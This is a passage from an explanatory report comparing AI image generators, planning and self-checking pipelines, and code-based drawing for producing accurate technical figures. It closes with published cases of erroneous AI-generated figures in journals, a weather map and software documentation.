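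The broadest recent test is *InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of posters, receipts, technical diagrams, screens and other pictures with a lot of information. It tested 16 model configurations on 281 prompts, with one picture per prompt. Each picture is scored out of 100 for text, attributes, layout and consistency, which covers whether labels and values belong to the right things. Half of each score comes from specific checks, using OCR for text and five questions for each of the other three. The other half is a judge model's overall assessment.

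| Model | Text | Attributes | Layout | Consistency | Average, easiest prompts | Average, hardest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.0 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 | 87.5 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.2 | 87.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 84.2 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 82.6 |
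| Nano Banana Pro | 81.5 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 80.9 |

GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, OpenAI's faster September model, was less accurate than the older GPT-Image-2. Text was the weakest of the four areas for 13 of the 16 configurations. Xu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's Images 2.6 or Google's Nano Banana 3.

GPT-Image-2 had an average score of 93.6, but only 55.9% of its 281 pictures passed in all four areas, with a score of at least 90 in each. Of the 197 pictures that passed on text, 40 failed in at least one other area. Across all 16 configurations, 49.1% of the pictures that passed on text failed in another area, so a proofreader who checked only the spelling would have accepted them.

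The threshold of 90 is also more lenient than requiring everything to be correct. A picture can completely fail one of the five layout questions and still score 90 for layout if the judge's overall assessment is perfect, and the text check doesn't separately penalize extra words. The share of GPT-Image-2's pictures with no errors could therefore be well below 55.9%. The benchmark's scores had a rank correlation of 0.856 with human ratings on 385 pictures.

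*ChartGalaxy++* (2026) compares the elements of generated charts, and the relations between them, with those the charts should contain. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, the precision version, did best overall, with F1 scores of 69.3 out of 100 for elements and 64.2 for spatial relations. These scores are for individual elements and relations, so few whole charts are likely to be perfect.

The ranking of the leading models also depends on the task. *LogicVal* (2026) uses prompts that combine a number of objects with one logical constraint, and people checked the pictures. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 85% of cases and GPT-Image-2 in 58%. For constraints that compare two counts, the rates were 100% and 40% respectively. So GPT-Image-2's lead on information-rich pictures doesn't make it the safer choice for a diagram that depends on exact numbers of parts.

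Systems that combine several tools have also improved on the IGenBench results. *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves illustrations to an image model, draws exact text and charts with code, and then checks the result and repairs errors. On all 600 prompts, its all-correct rate was 59%, compared with 49% for Nano Banana Pro working from the prompt alone. Without the repair step, the system's rate was 45%.

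## Do planning, self-checking and editing remove the errors?

Planning, self-checking and editing all reduce errors without replacing the image generator, but each can also introduce new errors. In planning, a language model turns the request into a detailed specification before the generator draws anything. In self-checking, the system inspects its own picture and redraws it if it finds a fault. In editing, a person looks at the picture and asks for one change at a time.

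Suppose the technical writer also needs a diagram of a cooling circuit. Water flows from the tank to the pump, the heat exchanger, the filter, and back to the tank. The image model draws four labelled boxes in a ring, joined by four arrows. Everything is right except the last arrow, which points from the tank to the filter.

### Planning before drawing

With planning, a language model would first describe the whole picture in words. It would give each box a place in the ring and list every arrow with its start and end, such as "an arrow from FILTER to TANK, with its head touching TANK". The image model would then draw from this longer description, which is less ambiguous than "back to the tank".

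Planning can fail in two ways. If the plan mentions only "an arrow between the filter and the tank", an image model that receives nothing else can't recover the arrow's direction. The image model can also draw a complete plan incorrectly. On GenOlympiad, rewritten prompts helped far more with tasks that needed a calculation than with tasks that needed exact drawing.

PaperBanana is a planning pipeline for scientific diagrams. It takes the text of a paper and a caption, retrieves published diagrams as examples, plans the content and style with a language model, and passes the resulting prompt to an image model. *SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler pipeline on 110 diagrams, ten of each of 11 types. In the simpler pipeline, a language model reads the paper and writes the prompt in one step, so the test compares a lot of planning with a little. Both pipelines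 used GPT-5.4 for the text and Nano Banana Pro for the drawing.

A judge model scored each generated diagram and the published original on the same criteria. The final score is the generated diagram's score divided by the sum of the two scores, so 0.5 means the judge rated them equally. Content accuracy, one part of the score, covers facts, terms and details.

| Type of diagram | Overall, simple | Overall, PaperBanana | Content accuracy, simple | Content accuracy, PaperBanana |
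|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 types | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.465 | 0.516 |
| Worked examples | 0.374 | 0.482 | 0.305 | 0.444 |
| Algorithms | 0.467 | 0.567 | 0.436 | 0.548 |
| Computer systems | 0.495 | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Conceptual frameworks | 0.582 | 0.570 | 0.585 | 0.569 |
| Experimental set-ups | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.432 |

PaperBanana did better overall and on seven of the 11 types, but its content accuracy was lower on computer systems, conceptual frameworks and experimental set-ups. A diagram of an experimental set-up shows which device connects to which, so it is the type most like the cooling circuit. Wang and colleagues suggest the planning stage may drop details or impose too rigid a structure, but say their results can't establish the cause.

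With only ten diagrams per type, the differences may also depend on the language model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 in PaperBanana, the score for experimental set-ups rose from 0.461 to 0.520, while the score for timelines fell from 0.527 to 0.444. The choice of image model affected the overall score much more. That score stayed between 0.495 and 0.531 across the four language models that Wang and colleagues tried, but fell to 0.282 when Seedream 5 replaced Nano Banana Pro, so a good plan didn't make up for weaker drawing.

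A score near 0.5 also doesn't mean that a diagram is as good as the published one. Three doctoral students compared the simple pipeline's diagrams with the originals and preferred the original in 70 of the 105 pairs on which their judgements didn't conflict. The judge model still gave these diagrams an average score close to 0.5. It agreed with the students on 94% of the pairs where they preferred the generated diagram, but on only 81% of those where they preferred the original.

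Better examples can improve the plan. *DiagramBank* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 57,100 diagrams from machine-learning papers and used them as PaperBanana's reference pool, with Qwen3.8-27B as planner and Qwen-Image-2.1 as image model. In each of 292 test cases, a judge compared the generated diagram with the published original. The generated diagram scored 100 points if the judge preferred it, 50 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average was 3.8 without references, 4.6 with PaperBanana's own pool of 292 diagrams and 7.9 with DiagramBank. Even with DiagramBank, the generated diagrams nearly always lost to the originals.

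The references seem to help more with organization than with exact details. On the scientific figures in BizGenEval, references from DiagramBank raised the overall score from 51.1 to 55.6, but the score on the hard questions, which test fine details, rose only from 42.0 to 42.5. Still, in a blind comparison of 20 pairs of diagrams, four evaluators favoured the version made with references in 14 cases and the other version in one, with five ties.

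### Inspecting and redrawing

A self-checking system would handle the wrong arrow like this:

1. The image model draws the cooling circuit.
2. A judge model compares the picture with the request and reports that the arrow between the filter and the tank points the wrong way.
3. The judge model writes a correction, such as "reverse the arrow so that its head touches TANK".
4. The image model edits the picture or draws a new one.
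5. The judge model checks the result, and the cycle repeats until the picture passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

OpenAI offers something like this in ChatGPT, where Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that includes "output verification", which The Next Web reported was available only to paying subscribers at launch. OpenAI doesn't state in its description how often the verification catches a wrong arrow.

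The cycle fails if the judge model misses the error. Wang and colleagues saw this with AutoFigure, another diagram pipeline. Of its 110 diagrams, 98 had severe defects such as missing characters or overlapping text. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, missed the defects in 52 of the 98, and in 39 of those 52 it gave favourable descriptions and high scores.

Training a model specifically for inspection helps with some of this. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to inspect scientific images. It learned first from about 48,000 worked examples, then from two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded reasoning that covered a checklist for the image, and the second rewarded correct explanations and corrections.

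The team tested it on 1,350 cases. To create the wrong ones, they planted an error in a correct image, such as a bypassed resistor, or changed the task, for example from a parallel circuit to a series one. Each model had to decide whether the image was right, explain why and, if it was wrong, write an instruction that would fix it. The table gives percentages, with the fixes counted over the wrong images only:

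| Model | Right verdict, overall | Usable fix, overall | Right verdict, instruction following | Usable fix, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGen-Verifier | 86.3 | 57.4 | 75.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.0 | 64.8 | 79.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.7 |

The overall figures average three groups of tasks: following instructions, solving problems in school subjects, and world knowledge. SciGen-Verifier did best on world knowledge, where 94.2% of its verdicts were right. But both general models did better than SciGen-Verifier on following instructions, and the wrong arrow is a failure of that kind. SciGen-Verifier may also do less well on other material, because its training examples came from the same collections as the test, although no source item appeared in both.

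All three models were much better at judging images than at suggesting fixes. On instruction following, the best model gave a usable fix for only about 60% of the wrong images, so the cycle would often stop, or continue with poor advice, before the image model could correct the arrow. The planted errors may also differ from those image models make. Chen and colleagues give one worked example of the complete repair cycle, which shows that it can succeed but not how often.

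The value of the judge's approval also depends on how hard the picture is to draw. Suppose a system keeps drawing new pictures until the judge model accepts one. If each picture has a chance $p$ of being right, and the judge model accepts a right picture with probability $s$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

With $s$ and $c$ both at 0.86, close to the best overall accuracy in the table, the results are:

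| Chance that a single picture is right | Chance that an accepted picture is right | Average number of pictures drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 41% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 24% | 5.7 |

An approved diagram is therefore probably right if it is simple, but may well be wrong if it has dozens of labels. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so the results will be worse if the image model keeps making an error that the judge model tends to miss.

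Self-checking has improved the output of actual systems but has not made it dependable. InfoAgent's repair step raised the share of its infographics that were flawless, but about four in ten still contained an error.

### Asking for one change at a time

In the third approach, the writer spots the wrong arrow and types, "Reverse the arrow between the filter and the tank. Leave everything else unchanged." This avoids the risk of a judge model missing the error. The image model then produces a new picture from the old one and the instruction.

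The file contains pixels, so the model has no separate arrow to turn round. It may reverse the arrow correctly but also redraw the FILTER label with a letter missing. A program can prevent this by copying every pixel outside a marked area from the old picture, but that doesn't protect anything inside the area, such as a label that the arrow touches.

In *PaperBanana-Interact*, Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) measured both the changes that succeed and the damage they do. They listed 3,518 requirements for 292 published diagrams, about 12 for each. In each of five turns, a language model acting as the user looked at the generated draft, picked one unmet requirement and asked for it in ordinary language.

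Wu and colleagues compared three ways of handling the requests, all starting from the same PaperBanana drafts. Nano Banana Pro edited the picture directly. PaperBanana-DirectRefine had a language model revise the prompt, then redrew the picture. Their own system, PaperBanana-Interact, also revised the prompt, but it checked each new picture against the current request, all earlier requests and the source text, for up to ten rounds per turn.

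| Method | Requests met when raised | Met requests later lost | Requirements met after five turns | Quality score after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 56.2% | 19.0% | 45.2% | 19.0 |
| PaperBanana-DirectRefine | 68.6% | 18.8% | 52.6% | 47.1 |
| PaperBanana-Interact | 77.2% | 12.6% | 58.0% | 61.2 |

The drafts started with a quality score of 50.3, on the same scale of wins, ties and losses as the DiagramBank test. Direct editing by Nano Banana Pro made the diagrams much worse, with sudden drops in visual quality and distorted shapes.

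Wu and colleagues call the loss of earlier changes forgetting. In one example, a user asked for "U-Net:" in front of two labels and got it, but it disappeared when later requests changed the style of the same blocks. Over five turns, a request has an average of two later turns in which it can be lost, ranging from four for a request in the first turn to none for one in the last. A loss of 12.6% over two turns is about 6.5% per turn.

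The cooling circuit has four boxes, four labels and three correct arrows. If each of these 11 features had an independent 6.5% chance of going wrong during a revision, all 11 would stay correct about 48% of the time. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because an unchanged feature is also recorded as lost if the judge model passes it before the revision and fails it afterward. The judge agreed closely, but not perfectly, with a human evaluator on 200 requirements.

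The 58% in the table is low partly because of how the test works. A draft met about a quarter of its 12 requirements, so around nine were missing, but the simulated user could raise only five. When the user raised three per turn, PaperBanana-Interact ended with 94.2% of requirements met, and GPT-Image-2, which edited its own drafts, reached 88.5%. If errors were independent, about 49% and 23% of diagrams, respectively, would meet all 12 requirements. However, the longer requests lowered quality. PaperBanana-Interact's final score was 54.5 instead of 61.2, and GPT-Image-2's fell from 41.6 for its drafts to 22.4 for its final diagrams.

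Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of self-checking by cutting the limit from ten rounds to one. The share of requests met when raised fell from 77.2% to 72.3%, and forgetting rose from 12.6% to 16.8%. The quality score fell much further, from 61.2 to 43.5. Repeated checking therefore improved the look and readability of the diagrams more than their compliance with individual requests. The system used all ten rounds in 22% of cases.

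Wu and colleagues asked 14 researchers to make a diagram for one of their own papers with PaperBanana-DirectRefine. All of them asked for changes, and their average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5. But in 11 of the 14 sessions, at least one revision caused a new problem. In four sessions a revision made the diagram less factually accurate, and in four a revision undid an earlier change.

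Results tend to get worse as edits accumulate. *AnchorEdit* (2026) reports that the success rates of three editing models on MSE-Bench, a general test with five edits in a row, fell from 95–98% on the first edit to 45–57% on the fifth. *MTEdit* (2026) found that picture quality declined steadily over eight edits for most methods, including closed models. According to *ACEdit* (2026), the usual tests stop after three to five edits, before such damage builds up.

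### Claims and tests of precise editing

OpenAI has promised precise editing more than once. In December 2025, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) claimed that GPT Image 1.5 "makes precise edits while keeping details intact". Its successor, GPT-Image-2, lost nearly half its quality score over five turns in the test by Wu and colleagues. Several of the team work at Google, but Google's Nano Banana Pro did worse than GPT-Image-2, so the result doesn't look like favouritism.

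OpenAI claims that each edit in Images 2.5 builds on earlier work without lowering the picture's quality over time. Users can also comment directly on an image, so it should be clear which arrow, for example, they mean.

An independent test partly supports these claims. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 58 editing models and systems on 1,000 tasks that require working out what should change, for example how a scene would look at a later time. Sunburst, the precision version of Images 2.5, came first with an accuracy of 56.6%. The researchers found that recent models preserved the rest of the picture well and that most of the difficulty lay in the reasoning.

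Reversing an arrow needs almost no reasoning, so Sunburst would probably succeed at it more than 56.6% of the time. The test is less informative about dense diagrams, where an error of a few pixels can change the meaning.

*SciDiagramEdit* (2026) allows a closer test of editing. It contains 364 pairs of figures from research papers, before and after their authors revised them, and lists 2,628 individual changes, or about seven per figure. If a model had a 90% chance of making each change correctly without disturbing anything else, and errors were independent, it would get all seven changes right in about 48% of figures.

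## When is it better to have the drawing made by code?

A language model can skip the image generator and write code that an ordinary program turns into a picture. SVG is a text format that web browsers display, and TikZ is a drawing language for the typesetting system LaTeX. Both give the position and size of every shape. Mermaid code only lists boxes and arrows, and the program positions them. A plotting script, often in Python, reads a table of numbers and draws a chart from it.

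These lines of TikZ draw the outline of the GenOlympiad panel and its two central circles:

```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}[x=0.5mm, y=0.5mm]
  \draw (0,0) rectangle (300,200);
  \draw (150,100) circle [radius=30];
  \draw (150,100) circle [radius=15];
\end{tikzpicture}
```

One unit here is half a millimetre, so the outer circle is 30 mm across, exactly a fifth of the panel's 150 mm width. Eight more lines of code would add the holes, slots and square cutout.

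The cooling circuit takes two lines of Mermaid:

```
flowchart LR
  TANK --> PUMP --> HX[HEAT EXCHANGER] --> FILTER --> TANK
```

The technical writer can check the direction of the last arrow by reading the code.

### What code guarantees and what it doesn't

A drawing program puts each shape at the coordinates in the code, draws as many shapes as the code lists, and prints the labels as typed. Running the same code again gives the same figure, and moving one shape leaves the others where they were.

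If the numbers in the code are wrong, the drawing will be wrong too. Code also doesn't resolve the ambiguity about where the panel's square cutout goes. The y-axis points up in TikZ and down in SVG, so the same numbers put the cutout above the circles in TikZ and below them in SVG.

It is safer for the script to calculate positions than for the language model to guess them. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, 2026) includes a Python script that draws a circle touching all three sides of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (2, 4). The script divides the triangle's area by half its perimeter to get the radius, 10/7.24 or about 1.38. If the model had guessed 1.5, the circle would have crossed all three sides, and the script would still have run without an error message. Kashyap and colleagues inspected 200 diagrams made by code or by image models, and they often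 found code-drawn diagrams that ran without errors and looked clean but had the wrong geometry.

Engineering parts are a harder test. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) had AI agents build 3D models of mechanical parts in FreeCAD, a free design program, from written specifications or dimensioned drawings. A part gets full credit for volume only if the error is at most 0.1%, and none if it reaches 1%. The best of 13 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61% over the 100 tasks and 85% on those that started from a drawing. The scores also depend on how the agent constructs the model, so they don't measure the share of parts with correct dimensions. They do show that a script can run and still produce a part that doesn't meet its specification.

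Code doesn't prevent overlaps either. Every line of an SVG file can be valid while a label spills out of its box, and the language model won't notice unless it looks at the finished picture. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Figures as Programs*, tested this on 292 method diagrams from machine-learning papers. A judge model compared each generated diagram with the published one. The scale is the one from the DiagramBank test, on which 50 means that wins and losses balance:

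| Method | Faithfulness to the paper | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole SVG in one call | 30.8 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 25.3 | 37.3 | 22.6 |
| PaperBanana with Nano Banana Pro | 31.5 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
| FigTree | 46.2 | 51.4 | 59.6 |

The SVG from a single call was slightly more faithful than Nano Banana Pro's picture but very hard to read. FigTree, the team's own system, uses the same Claude model but divides the diagram into regions. An agent writes a short piece of SVG for each region, and the agent that assembles the pieces draws the arrows between regions. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looks at both the picture and the code, so it can trace an overflowing label to the line of code that causes it.

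FigTree's lead over image models depends on the measure. GPT-Image-2 scored only 1.4 overall in the comparison with published diagrams. When a judge instead rated each diagram from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, GPT-Image-2 averaged 8.28 and FigTree 8.39.

Liu and colleagues also started from a diagram with deliberate defects and had a model request eight rounds of corrections to either the SVG or a pixel version. The SVG improved steadily and ended up better than the pixel version. Pixel images often get worse with repeated edits, so the SVG's steady improvement may be the strongest practical argument for using code when a figure will need several revisions.

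Pictures drawn by code are usually plainer. *SciFig* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes TikZ and SVG figures as editable but less rich than human designs, and image-model figures as polished but hard to revise. Hu and colleagues also found GPT-6 Astra's code-drawn pictures less pleasing, although they led on GenOlympiad.

### Code writers and image models on the same tasks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Image Synthesis*, compared the two approaches on illustrations for science problems. The code writers planned each figure and then wrote a Python script, with up to three retries if the script failed. A judge model answered factual questions from each picture, and the picture passed only if every answer was right. The table gives the percentage that passed for two pairs of models, each pair from one developer:

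| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro, code | Nano Banana Pro, image | Qwen3, code | Qwen-Image, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 64.4 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
| Physics | 75.4 | 62.5 | 43.4 | 28.1 |
| Chemistry | 59.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 40.3 |
| Biology | 76.5 | 74.5 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| Plots, tables, flowcharts and apparatus | 72.9 | 60.9 | 43.1 | 15.2 |

Code outperformed image models most clearly on figures that depend on exact positions. Asked to plot $y = x\ln x$, Nano Banana Pro drew a smooth, plausible curve that crossed the axis and turned in the wrong places. For a problem about a spring, however, it drew a textured spring and a hand, while the code produced a flat schematic.

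Biology was close to a tie. Lin and colleagues write that image models are stronger there, but in their results Gemini's code passed slightly more often than Nano Banana Pro's images. The percentages fit a set of 51 prompts, so the gap would be one picture. The judge model's separate quality score slightly favoured Nano Banana Pro, 1.89 to 1.84 out of 2.

Statistical plots show a similar division. *PaperBanana* (2026) compared plots drawn by an image model, Nano Banana Pro, with plots that Gemini 3 Pro made by writing code. The image model's plots were more readable and attractive but less faithful to the data. It reproduced sparse plots accurately, but in dense ones it invented numbers or repeated elements. The paper suggests image generation for sparse plots and code for dense ones. If people will read values from a chart, code seems the better choice even when the data are sparse, because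 a plotting script can take the data straight from a file.

The broadest comparison on identical prompts is Math-Vision Diagrams, which has 2,920 prompts based on figures from mathematics competitions. Nine of its eleven models wrote TikZ, SVG or Python, and two image models from Google drew the picture directly. Each model had one attempt per prompt and couldn't inspect the result. To measure whether the lines were in the right places, Kashyap and colleagues extracted the outlines from each picture and from the reference figure and calculated their IoU, the overlap measure from the layout tests, on which 1 is a perfect match. The overlap scores below cover the 1,068 prompts for which all eleven models produced a picture:

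| Model | Method | Prompts that gave a picture | Overlap of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | code | 70.7% | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | code | 89.1% | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek V3 | code | 91.6% | 0.082 |
| Nano Banana 2 | image | 100.0% | 0.071 |
| Nano Banana Pro | image | 99.6% | 0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | code | 90.0% | 0.043 |

The image models almost always returned a picture, but the best code-writing models placed the lines better. Three of the nine code-writing models, however, scored below both image models. GPT-5.4 came last, and Kashyap and colleagues found that it tended to write elaborate code with mistakes in the coordinates. A failed compilation is at least obvious, whereas a wrong drawing can go unnoticed.

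Even the best overlap score was only 0.1, partly because two correct drawings of the same prompt could share hardly any lines. One prompt, for example, asks for a circle with two diameters and a small labelled rectangle inside, but doesn't fix the circle's size or its place in the frame. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are near the bottom of the scale and call for better measures. The results are reasonable evidence that good code writers place lines more accurately, but they don't show how many diagrams were right.

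Labels were the most common problem for both kinds of model, which invented labels, left some out or put them in the wrong place. Code guarantees that a label appears as typed, but the language model still has to choose the right text and position.

### Setting the labels separately

A third option is to have an image model draw the picture without words and then add the labels as ordinary text. For the pump, the technical writer would ask for an unlabelled cutaway, open it in a drawing program, type the five names and draw the five lines.

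This leaves the image model with five of the pump diagram's 15 requirements: the bolt count, two colours, the inlet's position and the ban on other text. If the model met each requirement 95% of the time and errors were independent, 77% of pictures would be usable, compared with 46% if it had to meet all 15. The writer still has to check the bolts, and the SEAL line has nothing to point to if the picture doesn't show a recognizable seal.

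InfoAgent works on the same principle, since it leaves only the illustrations in an infographic to an image model.

Other systems start with a finished picture and try to recover the text. According to *LiveFigure* (2026), the diagram pipeline AutoFigure reads the labels with OCR and puts them back as editable text, but leaves everything else as pixels. *sketch-plot* (2026) describes a tool that divides a generated figure into pieces. The user can open a piece as SVG and change its text, colours and lines without calling the image model again. The system in *Crafter* (2026) converts the whole picture to SVG.

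Conversion is useful because some publishers want vector files, which store shapes instead of pixels and stay sharp at any size. *LiveFigure* names *Nature* and *Science* among these publishers. But Liu and colleagues point out that the image model's errors are likely to survive conversion. For example, an arrow that points the wrong way would become editable but still need correcting. Labels that a person types from the start avoid this problem.

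### Repainting a code-drawn diagram

Image models can also improve the look of an existing diagram. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) built AutoIllustrate, which uses an image model this way. Claude plans the figure and writes each panel as a file for draw.io, a diagram editor in which every box and arrow is a separate object. Python scripts calculate the coordinates and check for overlaps, and a vision model inspects the panels. GPT Image 2 then repaints the exported picture in a more polished style, and another check compares the result with the original. If no repainted version passes, the tool returns the plain export.

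Lange and colleagues compared AutoIllustrate with two versions of PaperBanana, in which the image model works from text alone. They used the same 292 diagrams and scoring as in the FigTree test, and ran the comparison with two judge models:

| System | Faithfulness, GPT-6 Astra | Faithfulness, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Overall, GPT-6 Astra | Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIllustrate (Claude, then GPT Image 2) | 32.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
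| PaperBanana (Claude and GPT Image 2) | 18.2 | 53.1 | 18.3 | 56.5 |
| PaperBanana (Gemini and Nano Banana Pro) | 18.5 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 46.7 |

The ranking depends on which model judges the diagrams. With GPT-6 Astra as judge, AutoIllustrate came first and the PaperBanana version with GPT Image 2 came last. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, that PaperBanana version came first. Lange and colleagues trace the difference to small faults such as disconnected arrows. In one diagram, an arrow that should have entered a neural network stopped above a nearby label. GPT-6 Astra failed the diagram for this, while Gemini rated it as accurate. The stricter verdict is closer to what a technical editor needs, but no people rated these diagrams.

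Scores on this benchmark also vary between papers. PaperBanana with Nano Banana Pro scored 60.2 overall in its own paper and 36.0 in the FigTree paper.

An image model normally produces AutoIllustrate's final picture too, so the system's lead with the stricter judge doesn't show that code is better than image models. Lange and colleagues don't report a score for the draw.io diagrams before repainting, so it's unclear whether GPT Image 2 made them better or worse. The result suggests that an image model is more faithful when it starts from a finished diagram, although the two systems also differ in other ways. AutoIllustrate generally costs more per diagram and takes longer.

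Repainting can also introduce errors. GPT Image 2 tended to turn one-way arrows into two-way ones, and in one published example the arrow labelled "No weight transport" gained a second head. In the cooling circuit, a second head would show water flowing both ways. The draw.io file stays editable, but the repainted picture is pixels, so after any change to the diagram someone has to repaint it and check every arrow again. If accuracy matters more than polish, it's simpler to publish the draw.io version.

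### Matching the method to the figure

| Figure | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chart with many values | Plotting script that reads the data from a file | *PaperBanana*: the image model invented numbers in dense plots |
| Geometry, circuit or physics diagram | Code that calculates positions from the given values | Lin and colleagues: in physics, 75.4% of Gemini's code-drawn figures passed, against 62.5% from Nano Banana Pro |
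| Panel or part with fixed dimensions | TikZ, SVG or design software, with dimensions that a person has checked | Hu and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra's code passed 40.8% of precision tasks, and the best image model 17.1%. Chen and colleagues: the best agent averaged only 61% on engineering parts |
| Flowchart or method diagram | SVG written in small pieces, with a check of the finished picture | Liu and colleagues: 59.6 overall, against 3.8 for SVG written in one call |
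| Infographic with illustrations | Image model for the illustrations, code for the charts and text | InfoAgent: 59% flawless, against 49% for Nano Banana Pro alone |
| Cell, organ or other organic subject | Image model for the drawing, with labels typed on top | Lin and colleagues: image models draw richer scenes and roughly match code on biology. FEPBench: GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.39 out of 1 for labels |
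| Polished version of a finished diagram | Image model that starts from the diagram, followed by a check of every arrow | Lange and colleagues: repainting sometimes added false arrowheads |
| Decorative picture with no exact requirements | Image model | Hu and colleagues: code-drawn pictures were less pleasing |

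## What has happened when wrong generated figures were published?

Wrong figures from image generators have appeared in scientific journals, a weather forecast and software documentation. Reporters and publishers have documented five cases in some detail since 2024. An image generator certainly or almost certainly made the figures in four of these cases, and readers suspect the same of the fifth.

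| Figure | Where it appeared | Most obvious error | How long it stood | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat anatomy | A Frontiers journal, February 2024 | Nonsense labels, impossible anatomy | 3 days | Midjourney |
| Infographic on autism diagnosis | *Scientific Reports*, November 2025 | Nonsense labels | 9 days before a warning, under three weeks before retraction | Not known |
| Wind forecast map | US National Weather Service, January 2026 | Invented towns | A few days | Not known |
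| Git workflow | Microsoft's training site, until February 2026 | Garbled caption, wrong arrows | Four or five months, by one estimate | Not known |
| Photographs of tissue samples | *Journal of Translational Medicine*, December 2025 | Ruler with 12 divisions per centimetre | Nearly 11 months before public questions | Not known, and no one has confirmed that AI made them |

### Nonsense labels in two journals

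*Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) reviewed research on the stem cells that produce sperm. Its first figure should have shown how researchers obtain these cells from rats, but it showed a rat with enormous, impossible genitals and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". The article stated that Midjourney had made the images.

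The article appeared on 13 February 2024, and scientists were soon sharing the rat on social media. Frontiers retracted the article on 16 February. The notice, *Retraction* (2024), mentions concerns about "the nature of its AI-generated figures" and adds that the article fell short of the journal's standards of rigour. The journal had published the article even though, according to Frontiers, one reviewer had objected to the figures and the authors had not responded.

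The *Scientific Reports* paper described a machine-learning system for diagnosing autism and explaining the result to parents. Its first figure was an infographic of how the system works, so it needed readable stages in the right order. *Don’t trust anything from the Anhui Vocational College of Press and Publishing* (2025), on Freethought Blogs, lists "runctitional" and "Fexcectorn" among the figure's labels and points out that the figure's charts have no labels. A bicycle stands for autism. *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, in the journalist's newsletter No Breakthroughs, notes that the word AUTISM seems to point to a small orb just outside a brain.

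Readers disagreed about what some of the labels said. Freethought Blogs read one as "frymbiai", while a commenter on telescoper.blog's *More AI garbage* (2025) read what seems to be the same word as "Frymblal". The letters were probably malformed, a fault that OCR-based tests often miss.

The paper appeared on 19 November 2025, and several people who look for faulty research posted about it. On 28 November the editors added a note warning readers that they were considering criticisms of the paper; NeuroDojo's *More A.I. slop with the autism bicycle* (2025) reproduces the note. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in early December. The preprint server Research Square then withdrew its copy, *Bridging the Gap* (2025), with a notice dated 8 December.

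### Invented towns and reversed arrows

The National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted the weather map, a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave a town called "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed smaller gusts for "Whata Bod", but neither place exists. Mellen reported in the Washington Post story *‘Whata Bod’* that several other places on the map were also fictitious and that it contained spelling and geographical errors. The agency, which had made similar errors before, confirmed that the map was linked to generative AI.

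An agency spokeswoman said that the office had used AI to create the base map, the background on which forecasters display their data. beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’* quotes the statement and the agency's position that its staff don't commonly use AI for public content, though it doesn't prohibit this. The office deleted the post the day the Post asked about it. The replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

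Image models are poorly suited to making base maps. Ordinary mapping software prints the stored name of every town exactly. The office could have used an image model for decoration, but it used one for the part that readers needed to be right.

Microsoft's diagram appeared on its training site, Microsoft Learn, in a module called "Introduction to GitHub". It was supposed to show how programmers develop changes to a program on separate branches and then merge them. The software engineer Vincent Driessen had drawn the original in 2010 for an article about his branching method, and readers recognized it in Microsoft's version.

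One caption in the copy read "Bugfixes from rel, branch may be continvoucly morged back into develop". Driessen also found arrows that were missing or pointed the wrong way. A user, dazfuller, joked that "Tim" was working in the opposite direction, apparently because the time arrow was misspelled and reversed. Arrows carry most of the information in a diagram like this, and a programmer who followed a reversed one could merge unfinished work into the released version of a program.

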